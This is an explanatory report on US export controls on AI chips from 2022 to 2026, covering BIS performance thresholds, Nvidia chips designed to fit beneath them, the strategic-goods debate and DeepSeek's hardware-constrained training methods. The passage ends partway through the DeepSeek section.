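# Export controls on AI chips and the incentives they create

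## What chip export controls are and why governments use them

An export control is a law that requires government permission to sell a good abroad. States have long used such laws for weapons and for goods with both civil and military uses. On 7 October 2022 the United States extended them to AI chips, which are data-centre processors designed to train artificial intelligence models or to run them afterwards. China was the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on applications and pursues violations. Most of the best-known AI chips come from the American company Nvidia. China's main alternative is Huawei's Ascend series.

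The case for the controls rests on two claims about compute, the computing power needed to train and use AI systems. The first is that whoever has more compute will lead in AI, and the second is that limiting a rival's supply can hold the rival back. Supporters and critics disagree about both claims. They also disagree about side effects, since each rule gives chip designers, AI developers, cloud companies and foreign governments new incentives, some of which work against the rule's purpose.

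### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive goods called the Commerce Control List. AI chips are listed under code 3A090, whose main terms date from the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The entry describes chips by performance rather than by product name, so it covers graphics processors, Google tensor processors and custom-made chips if they are fast enough. Designers can read the performance limits in advance.

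Whether the seller of a listed chip needs an export licence depends first on where the chip is going. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. The most important is Country Group D:5, which according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them; Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43 in all. The seller also needs a licence, wherever the chip is going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

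BIS then reviews the application under a set policy. It normally approves applications under a presumption of approval and rejects them under a presumption of denial, while under case-by-case review the applicant has to argue for a licence. This step matters a great deal because BIS can change the review policy without changing the list. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, on certain conditions, but kept them on the list. BIS can also notify a single company that a product now needs a licence, as it did in April 2025 with the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may ship listed goods without a licence.

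American law would not obviously apply to a chip made in Taiwan and shipped to a buyer in China, the route most AI chips would take. The foreign direct product rule is meant to close that gap. In outline, it applies US rules to a foreign-made chip if the chip is bound for a covered destination or buyer, and if either American technology or software went directly into making it or the factory's essential machines are themselves products of such technology. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines and design software. The rule extends even to Chinese chips. In May 2025, BIS said it presumed that three of Huawei's Ascend models had needed American permission and had never received it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), interprets this as a ban on selling,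 financing, servicing or even using them, for Americans and foreigners alike.

These controls apply to shipments of physical goods. BIS had earlier advised that a company selling computing capacity falls outside the rules because it ships nothing to its customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Much of the industry therefore believed that a Chinese firm that could not buy a chip could rent one in Malaysia. BIS did not write a rule expressly for such remote access until November 2026. The rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of compute, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS now maintains that its 2023 wording already covered the practice, a claim that National Law Review's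 *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks.

Sellers do much of the enforcement. Under the remote-access rule, a supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the legal definition includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier's failure to ask is unlikely to protect it. When BIS invited comments on its first rules, one commenter warned that smaller firms would be unable to follow them and would give up lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that the rules were too complex but simplified the calculations. Other commenters wanted more notice. BIS replied that six months' notice in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile parts and machines, and any control announced in advance creates the same incentive.

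### What the rules measure

The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it as

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and the factor 2 reflects the industry's habit of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise and quicker to handle, so the same chip does more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length puts both on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so has a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.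 If a chip's formats give different results, the highest counts. Manufacturers also advertise faster figures for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros; BIS ignores those.

A limit on TPP alone would leave an obvious way round. A buyer who may not have one large chip could order several small ones and wire them together. For this reason BIS uses a second figure:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area**

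A chip's performance density is its TPP divided by the area of its logic silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 6.7 if that area is 300 square millimetres, and 3.3 if it is 600. The smaller chip is better suited to building a large cluster, and the thresholds apply to denser chips at a lower TPP.

Processing speed matters because training a model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding billions of numbers, over and over. But the processor must fetch the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from the memory beside it before it can multiply them, so slow memory can leave a fast processor idle. If a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each and the memory moves 5,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can read the whole model 50 times a second. Each new word of an answer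 takes roughly one full reading, so a single user gets at most about 50 words a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Manufacturers raise this limit by using high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which they stack in layers right next to the processor.

Links between chips also matter because no single chip can train a leading model. Developers split the work across thousands of chips, which exchange results after every step and sit idle while waiting for them.

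The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed what its chip controls measure several times. In 2022 it measured a chip's processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips, and in 2023 it replaced link speed with performance density. In December 2024 it added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory itself. When it eased controls on H200-class chips in January 2026, it capped both their memory bandwidth and their total processing performance (TPP). A designer who wants to keep selling to China has reason to improve whatever BIS doesn't measure.

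### Why chips, when ideas move freely

Chips are easier for governments to control than most of what goes into an AI system. Researchers publish their methods, engineers change employers, and anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them and ask where they are, and each chip can be in only one data centre at a time. Training a leading model takes enough chips to fill a building and draw as much power as a town.

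AI chips also depend on a small number of companies. Nvidia designs most of those sold outside China. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto silicon) that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply almost all the high-bandwidth memory. Rules that bind these six companies therefore cover most of the world's supply, and BIS now relies on the companies to carry out checks. In January 2025, it published extra due diligence measures for advanced chips, directed largely at the factories that make and package them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Because most of these companies are foreign, the controls work only as long as allied governments cooperate or the foreign direct product rule can compel their firms to comply.

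Chips are easier to control than ideas, but the difference is one of degree, and Washington has tried to control models too. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set up a worldwide licensing system for chips, also controlled the weights of advanced models, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted those controls by the end of the month. This was possible only because Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers. Nobody could have recalled an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for download. Chips are also hard to keep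 under control once sold, because they are small for their price and BIS depends on other people to tell it where they went after the first sale.

### Five aims that call for different rules

The official reason for the controls is military. BIS wrote in 2023 that advanced chips help China develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants AI models trained on such chips in order to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. BIS chose to control sales by country and by where the buyer is headquartered, rather than block only the army and its suppliers. The same chip works equally well for a shopping site and a weapons laboratory, and an exporter has little means of telling how it will be used.

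Keeping a lead in AI is a relative aim, and it can justify nearly opposite policies. The Diffusion Rule pursued it through broad controls that applied to friendly countries as well as hostile ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the rule as a framework for regulating the global spread of the most advanced models and of large clusters of chips. A year later, BIS cited American leadership in AI as its reason for making it easier to sell H200-class chips to China. Whether a sale helps or harms the lead depends on how much compute China gains and how much revenue and customer loyalty American firms gain, which are hard to compare. Nvidia, which has money at stake, stresses the gains to American firms. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* puts Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips to the Chinese region at $2.4 billion for the three months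 to October 2026.

A government trying to slow a rival's chip industry would start by restricting the machines that make chips. BIS has restricted those since 2022, and the Match Act, a bill before Congress, would compel US allies to stop selling them to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Banning the chips themselves conflicts with this aim, because a Chinese AI developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and its orders help pay for Huawei's next generation of chips. A government that cared only about slowing Chinese chipmaking might well sell the chips and withhold the machines.

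Governments also use export controls as leverage in negotiations. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions of the Entity List and similar lists to any company at least half owned by listed firms. About six weeks later, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the bureau suspended the rule for a year. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China agreed in exchange to suspend its own export controls on rare earths, metals needed for electronics and magnets. The Affiliates Rule covers far more than chips, but any export control gives a government leverage only if the government is willing to lift it. If buyers and sellers expect that to happen, they will plan for the control's end, and it will restrict less.

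Some AI researchers and developers also argue that controls could allow more time for safety work, because a country well ahead can slow down to test its systems without falling behind. Controls can at most provide that lead, and someone would still have to be willing to give up part of it to do the testing.

### When a good is strategic

All five aims assume that AI chips are a strategic good, one whose effects on national power its price leaves out. Politicians use the word freely. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to give it a definite meaning, and proposed a formula:

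**Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization**

Importance is a good's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm to people outside the transaction, which firms or individual branches of the military will not properly take into account on their own. Nationalization is the degree to which that effect favours one nation over its rivals. The formula multiplies the three factors, so a good that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are important to an army, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so there is no externality for high-level policy to correct. Basic medical research has large externalities, but it is not strategic because they spread to every country.

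Ding and Dafoe distinguish three sources of externality. The cumulative logic applies to industries such as aircraft engines, where experience and scale build on themselves and create high barriers to entry. The infrastructure logic applies to goods that raise productivity across a whole economy, as railways did. The dependency logic applies to goods with so few suppliers that an adversary could cut off the supply. Ding and Dafoe find all three in computer chips.

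There is a good case that AI chips are important, but it can be disputed. Ding and Dafoe regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and expect such technologies to need decades and many complementary inventions before they pay off in full. On that view, a country gains more from spreading AI through its economy than from owning the fastest chips in a given year, and they thought dependency received too much of the attention. They were writing in 2020, before chatbots and coding agents, and their objection becomes weaker the faster AI improves and the more that improvement depends on compute.

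The strongest argument for controls is that chip sales can create an externality, a harm that neither the buyer nor the seller bears. When Nvidia sells a chip to a Chinese buyer, the price covers the cost of making it but not any harm to the United States if the chip ends up in military use. The usual case for subsidies is less secure. Ding and Dafoe cite a study in which semiconductor firms captured most of the benefit of their own research, which would leave the government with less to correct.

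AI chips do worst on nationalization, the degree to which a country can keep an asset's benefits to itself. A country can keep physical chips and the military gains from them, but what people make with chips often crosses borders. Cloud companies rent compute to customers abroad, and developers publish open-weight models that a rival can download the same day. The more this happens, the less advantage a country gets from its stock of chips.

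Even when a good passes all three tests, the tests don't determine whether a government should restrict its export. Ding and Dafoe use chipmaking equipment as an example. American firms held about half the world market, so Washington could withhold equipment from China. This dependency logic favors restricting sales. But the industry also depends on scale and experience, so each sale an American firm gives up may strengthen a competitor in Europe or Japan. Ding and Dafoe's cumulative logic therefore favors selling as much as possible.

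Ding and Dafoe describe two historical cases that are relevant to chip controls. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. The British blockade cut off that supply. This hurt Germany, which might have lost the war much earlier if its chemists had not developed synthetic nitrogen. The effect of a chip control likewise depends on how long it takes to develop a substitute. In 1986 the United States defined strategic goods too broadly when it declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and elsewhere. Many of those tools were standard products with plenty of suppliers, and the limits held back new producers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain who would have made America less dependent on Japan. Narrow technical definitions like TPP help prevent controls from becoming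 that broad.

Ding and Dafoe's formula does not count ozone as strategic because, although it is important and has large externalities, it is not national. By the same reasoning, an AI accident that harmed all countries alike would not be strategic, and neither would research that prevents it, if everyone can use the results. A government that thought only in these terms would have strong reasons to hoard chips, good reasons to protect its companies' model weights from theft (a benefit that stays at home), and weak reasons to pay for safety. Ding and Dafoe accept that goods which help everyone may still merit public support, but the case for that support has to rest on a different argument from the one that justifies the controls.

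### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues the first controls on AI chips, supercomputers and advanced chipmaking equipment for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS replaces link speed with performance density and covers more countries | Mondaq |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory | Bureau of Industry and Security |
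| 13 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for chips worldwide | Mondaq |
| 16 January 2025 | BIS publishes due diligence measures for advanced chips | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule and warns against using Huawei's Ascend chips | Mondaq |
| 30 September 2025 | BIS publishes the Affiliates Rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |
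| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026 | Squire Patton Boggs |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for sales of H200-class chips to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| June 2026 | The government imposes and then lifts export controls on two Anthropic models | Lau and colleagues |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS extends the controls to remote access and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule | Jones Day |
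| Early December 2026 | Congressional leaders clear the Chip Security Act, AI Overwatch Act and Match Act for the annual defence bill; none is yet law | Eastland |

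## Performance thresholds and the chips designed to fit beneath them

Since 2022, Nvidia has built several chips for China that fall just within US performance limits. Each time, the company reduced only the kinds of speed that the current rule measured. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then changed what it measured, Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit the new limits.

### October 2022: processing speed and links

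Under the first rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. It had to score at least 4,800 on an early version of the measure BIS named total processing performance (TPP) a year later. Its links to other chips also had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions but excluding traffic between the chip and its own memory.

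Nvidia's leading chips met both conditions. The A100, released in 2020, performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The limits match the A100 so closely that BIS probably based them on it. The newer H100 scores 15,832, and its links carry 900 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia had to get below only one of the two limits to sell without a licence. It slowed the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying chips as basically identical to the originals. The H800 also lost some 64-bit arithmetic performance, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI. If Nvidia had kept the H100's links at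 full speed, it would have had to cut the chip's processing speed by about 70 percent to get below the performance limit of 4,800.

The BIS limit applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" fast links, so Nvidia could not comply by selling an ordinary A100 with its links slowed by a software setting that the buyer could undo.

Slower links delay jobs that are split across several chips, but not jobs that fit on one. Moving the same data takes 2.25 times as long at the H800's 400 gigabytes a second as at the H100's 900. If a cluster of H100s spends 90 seconds out of every 100 calculating and 10 waiting for data, a cluster of H800s doing the same work would wait 22.5 seconds and take 112.5 in all, an eighth longer. Engineers can reduce the delay by having the chips calculate while they exchange data, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with its H800s.

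### October 2023: density instead of links

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips outside its control could train AI models nearly as well as the chips inside it. It dropped the link condition and added performance density, or TPP per square millimetre of modern silicon. (BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the link-speed parameter, but the control text in the same document contains no such test.) The new limits had two tiers:

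| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A seller needed a licence to export data-centre chips in the upper tier, and BIS would normally refuse one for China. For lower-tier chips, the seller could notify BIS before the first shipment, wait 25 days, and ship if the government did not object, provided that the buyer was not military.

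To spare consumer products, BIS exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800, and let sellers use the notification procedure for faster ones. But this made a chip's legal status depend partly on how its maker advertised it, which gave makers a reason to present capable processors as gaming graphics cards.

The density limits make it expensive to stay outside both tiers. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 stays outside them only if its density is below 3.2, which requires at least 750 square millimetres of modern silicon (2,400 ÷ 3.2). At the H100's density, 124 square millimetres would give the same speed. A seller can meet the test with a large, low-density chip, but must then use several times as much silicon for each unit of compute.

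### The H20

Nvidia developed the H20 in response to the ban on the H100 and H800 in late 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The H20 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 limit, and a performance density of 2.9.

The table below gives each chip's TPP, calculated from Nvidia's peak speeds for 8-bit numbers, excluding the faster "sparse" figures. "Over" means the chip reached the limit.

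| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP (speed × 8) | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Over on speed and links: controlled | Over 4,800: controlled |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | Under on links: free | Over 4,800: controlled |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Over on speed and links: controlled | Over 4,800: controlled |
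| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Under on links: free | Over 4,800: controlled |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Under on speed: free | Under 2,400 and under 3.2: free |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Over on speed and links: controlled | Over 4,800: controlled |

Once BIS stopped measuring the speed of links between chips, Nvidia restored them to full speed in the H20 and gave it faster memory than the H100. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but could outperform it at some tasks.

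The H20 can serve a model to a single user faster than the H100, because memory speed limits how fast that user gets an answer and the H20's memory is faster. With a model of 100 billion one-byte weights, the H20 can produce at most about 40 words a second for that user and the H100 about 33. The H100 is faster when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip then does much more arithmetic each time it reads the weights. It is also far better for training, where a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100.

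With a margin of 1 percent, the exact definition of the performance measure matters. The 2022 rule used the bit length of the longest number going into or coming out of an operation. Many chips multiply 8-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so a literal reading of that rule could have quadrupled their score. Commenters said they could not tell how to calculate the figure. In 2023, after working on the definition with a technical advisory committee through which it consults industry, BIS counted only the numbers going into the multiplication. A clearer rule is easier to obey, but it also lets designers aim closer to the limit.

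A fixed performance limit, whatever it measures, encourages designers to build the best chip that stays just below it. A chip just above the limit cannot be sold in China without a licence, while one far below it loses sales to a rival's better chip. Designers therefore stay under the limit by giving up as little as possible of what customers value. The Chinese market is large enough to justify a special design. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has an obvious interest in the answer, estimated that the Chinese market for AI chips could reach $50 billion by 2026, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*.

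### The B30A

The approach stopped working with Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The fastest, the B300, has a TPP of 56,000. To get it below 2,400, Nvidia would have had to discard about 96 percent of the chip's processing speed, leaving little reason for anyone to buy it.

Nvidia designed the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip for China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that it would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best chip. The Trump administration had hinted that it might allow a version 30 to 50 percent weaker than the full product. A chip with half the B300's speed would have a TPP of 28,000, nearly six times the upper limit, so Nvidia was counting on Washington to set a higher limit. In late 2025, the White House refused to allow the sale. The Decoder reports that Nvidia had already sent samples to some Chinese customers and kept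 refining the design in case the policy changed.

### How large the gap is

Del Sozzo and colleagues tried to measure how much the rules limit buyers. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre processors released between 2007 and 2025, mostly from Nvidia's own documents, and filled some gaps from online databases or by inference. All the speeds in their data are theoretical peaks, which real programs seldom reach.

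Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300 with the highest-scoring Nvidia chip that a seller could export under each set of rules. Under the 2022 rules, when that chip was the H800, the B300's TPP was 3.54 times higher. Under the rules in force in 2025, when it was the H20, the B300's TPP was 23.6 times higher. After the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers, the ratio returned to 3.54. The two ratios match because the H800 and the H200 have the same processing speed, and TPP leaves out the links and memory that distinguish them.

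The 23.6-fold gap in TPP between the B300 and the H20 is based on the B300's performance on 4-bit numbers, at which it is unusually fast. On 8-bit numbers its TPP would be 36,000, about 15 times the H20's. The gap is much smaller per dollar, with the B300 delivering only 5.16 times as much TPP as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. A buyer short of money is therefore much less disadvantaged than one short of space, electricity or permission to import more chips. The comparison assumes that the controls work and that nobody outside their reach sells an equally good chip.

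In the same data, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, if BIS set a limit at the speed of the best chip and never changed it, the limit would be only an eighth of the best chip's speed after 4.3 years. Supporters of controls can count this as a strength, since the restriction tightens without any new rule. But once Chinese factories can mass-produce chips above a fixed limit, it mainly keeps American companies out of the market.

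Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any such gap will last. They point to Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from reaching the United States and continental Europe. The comparison is only partly reassuring for a country under controls today, because a copied textile machine stayed useful for decades, while a copy of a 2020 AI chip is already far behind the newest chips.

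### Other ways to draw the line

In a 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, a Republican who heads the House of Representatives' panel on China, proposed keeping export limits just ahead of China's known capabilities, so that the limits would rise as China's chip industry improved. He argued that the H20 should be compared with the best chip China can produce in volume rather than with the best American chips. By that standard, he thought the H20 was too good to export, especially because of its memory.

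The proposal addresses a weakness of fixed limits. If American firms may always sell something slightly better than the local product, Chinese developers have less reason to pay for Huawei's next generation, and they gain little beyond what they could buy at home. Tom's Hardware objects that the Chinese army does not need mass-produced chips and could use better ones made in small numbers. Demand also may not respond as hoped, because Beijing has told Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia's products regardless of quality.

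Quantity is a larger difficulty. Moolenaar's own figures suggest that Huawei's main manufacturer would make only about 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2025, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. If Nvidia could sell China a million chips that were each only about as good as Huawei's, the country's total compute would still rise several times over.

A moving limit would also give companies new reasons to argue about the facts. Nvidia would benefit from any finding that Huawei's chips were better than officials had thought, because the limit on Nvidia's exports would rise. Huawei would have reason to understate its progress to Washington while advertising it to customers. BIS would have to decide what counts as mass production and set separate limits for arithmetic and memory, since a chip can be ahead in one and behind in the other. Because a new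 chip takes years to design, chipmakers would probably meet a moving limit by disabling parts of existing products.

Another option is to cap total computing power. BIS has done this in a limited way since 2022 through its controls on supercomputers, which it defines as systems that reach 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) Moolenaar suspected that the Chinese company Tencent had crossed this limit by using H20s to train a model. Enough H20s together could exceed the limit even though each one was below the threshold for chips. One commenter had warned BIS that a Chinese operator could buy a computer below the limit and quietly enlarge it later. BIS replied that it would name more supercomputer operators on the Entity List and that exporters should look into suspicious cases.

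In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case review for certain chips and capped their sales to China. As Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains, a company's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could send up to 500,000 to China, with the same total TPP as about 3.3 million H20s. A maker limited to a number of chips would fill its allowance with the fastest ones permitted. BIS allows the ratio to be measured by either units or total performance, and a cap on total performance would remove that incentive.

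Tying the cap to American sales would give Nvidia a reason to keep an older chip in production and discount it at home, since every two sold there would allow it to sell one more to China. A company with several eligible products would have a separate allowance for each.

BIS has so far limited memory bandwidth only loosely. To qualify under the January 2026 rule, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS chose these limits to include the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, and the H20's memory bandwidth is well below the limit. BIS's earlier control on high-bandwidth memory would not have stopped the H20 either. It covers memory sold separately but, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, not memory already packaged with a processor.

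A limit on memory bandwidth set below the H20's 4,000 gigabytes a second would make chips worse at serving models. Designers could recover some of the loss by putting more memory on the processor itself, improving support for 4-bit weights, which require the chip to read half as much data as 8-bit weights, or speeding up the links between chips. Two chips that each hold half of a model can read their halves at the same time, so two chips limited to 3,000 gigabytes a second could together read 6,000, though the time spent exchanging results would reduce the gain. A limit on memory bandwidth would therefore again require a limit on link speed, a condition BIS dropped in 2023.

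In January 2026, BIS issued a rule that tried to prevent this kind of redesign in another way. According to Morgan Lewis, only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared can qualify for case-by-case review. This excludes models made only for export, but BIS will have to update the rule if it wants newer products to qualify. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before each shipment, whereas the 2022 and 2023 rules used the speed listed in the maker's own manual or brochure.

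## DeepSeek and the effect of scarce compute on research

Nvidia met the 2022 limits by redesigning its chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that publishes the weights of its models, designed its models and software to suit one of these chips, the H800. The resulting model, DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored about as well on DeepSeek's tests as the American models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is the best-documented case for the claim that scarce compute pushes researchers to find methods that need less of it. If the claim is true, this effect would undercut the controls.

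### The training run and its price

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip-hours and calculates their cost at an assumed rental price of $2 each.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
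| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Tokens are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pretraining V3 took the whole cluster about 54 days.

The $5.6 million total covers only V3's final training run, though it became famous as the price of a leading AI model. DeepSeek notes that it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of training the R1 model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. Anyone repeating the work without DeepSeek's findings would have to pay for failed experiments too.

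### How DeepSeek fitted the model to the chip

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain how the hardware shaped the design. They work at DeepSeek.

With so few chips, DeepSeek needed a model that does little arithmetic per token. A "dense" model uses all its weights on every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, in which most of the weights sit in blocks called experts and each token goes to only a few of them. In a typical layer, V3 scores 256 experts for each token and uses the best eight, plus a ninth that handles every token. In total, it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. At the rate of arithmetic it achieved with V3, DeepSeek's cluster would have needed about 17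 months to train a dense model of that size on the same text.

A mixture of experts reduces computation but requires more communication, because the experts are on different chips and tokens have to be sent between them. In V3's case, sending data over the H800's slow links took about as long as computing with it, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle about half the time.

DeepSeek's remedy was a scheduling method called DualPipe, which splits the work into small batches and feeds them into the chain of chips from both ends. Each chip can then calculate for one batch while it exchanges data for another. DeepSeek reports that nearly all the data exchange overlapped with calculation. However, the method required the cluster to hold two copies of the model's weights, and as many as 20 of each chip's processing units had to move data instead of calculating.

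DeepSeek also reduced the amount of data sent between chips. The H800's links to the other chips in its eight-chip server carry 400 gigabytes a second in total, or 200 in each direction. Between servers, each chip had only 50 gigabytes a second in each direction. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once for each server and then spreads over the faster links inside. In training, DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that splits single calculations across chips and depends heavily on fast links.

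Memory was another limit. As a model generates text, it stores a set of numbers for every earlier token and uses them to produce each new one. DeepSeek designed V3 to compress those numbers into a shorter list. V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 needs 516. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 for Llama 3.1.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications in 8-bit numbers, although developers usually trained in 16-bit. An H800 can calculate twice as fast in 8 bits, and the numbers take half the space. But 8 bits cannot represent very large and very small values together, so DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small groups so that an extreme value would affect only its own group. It also found that the H800 rounds its running totals, which caused errors of nearly 2 percent in one test. To limit these errors, it moved the totals into more precise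 storage at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training error differed by less than 0.25 percent from that of 16-bit training.

Even after all this, V3's chips averaged only about 390 trillion operations a second in pretraining, a fifth of the H800's 8-bit peak. Better software can give a buyer more usable compute from the same chip without changing its TPP, which counts only the peak.

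### The 2026 models

DeepSeek released a preview of its next generation of models on 24 April 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of which are active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about three times as much compute as V3's. V4-Flash took about a quarter less than V3, yet before post-training it beat V3.2, a later model of V3's size, on most of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek used its savings in compute to make both a model that needs less compute and a much larger one.

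The new models save the most computation and memory on long texts. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro needs 27 percent of V3.2's arithmetic for each new token at the end of a million-token text, and 10 percent of its attention memory. Some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and use only the 1,024 most relevant entries. Others merge 128 tokens at a time.

DeepSeek also worked out how fast the links between chips need to be if calculation is to hide all the traffic:

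**C ÷ B ≤ 2d**

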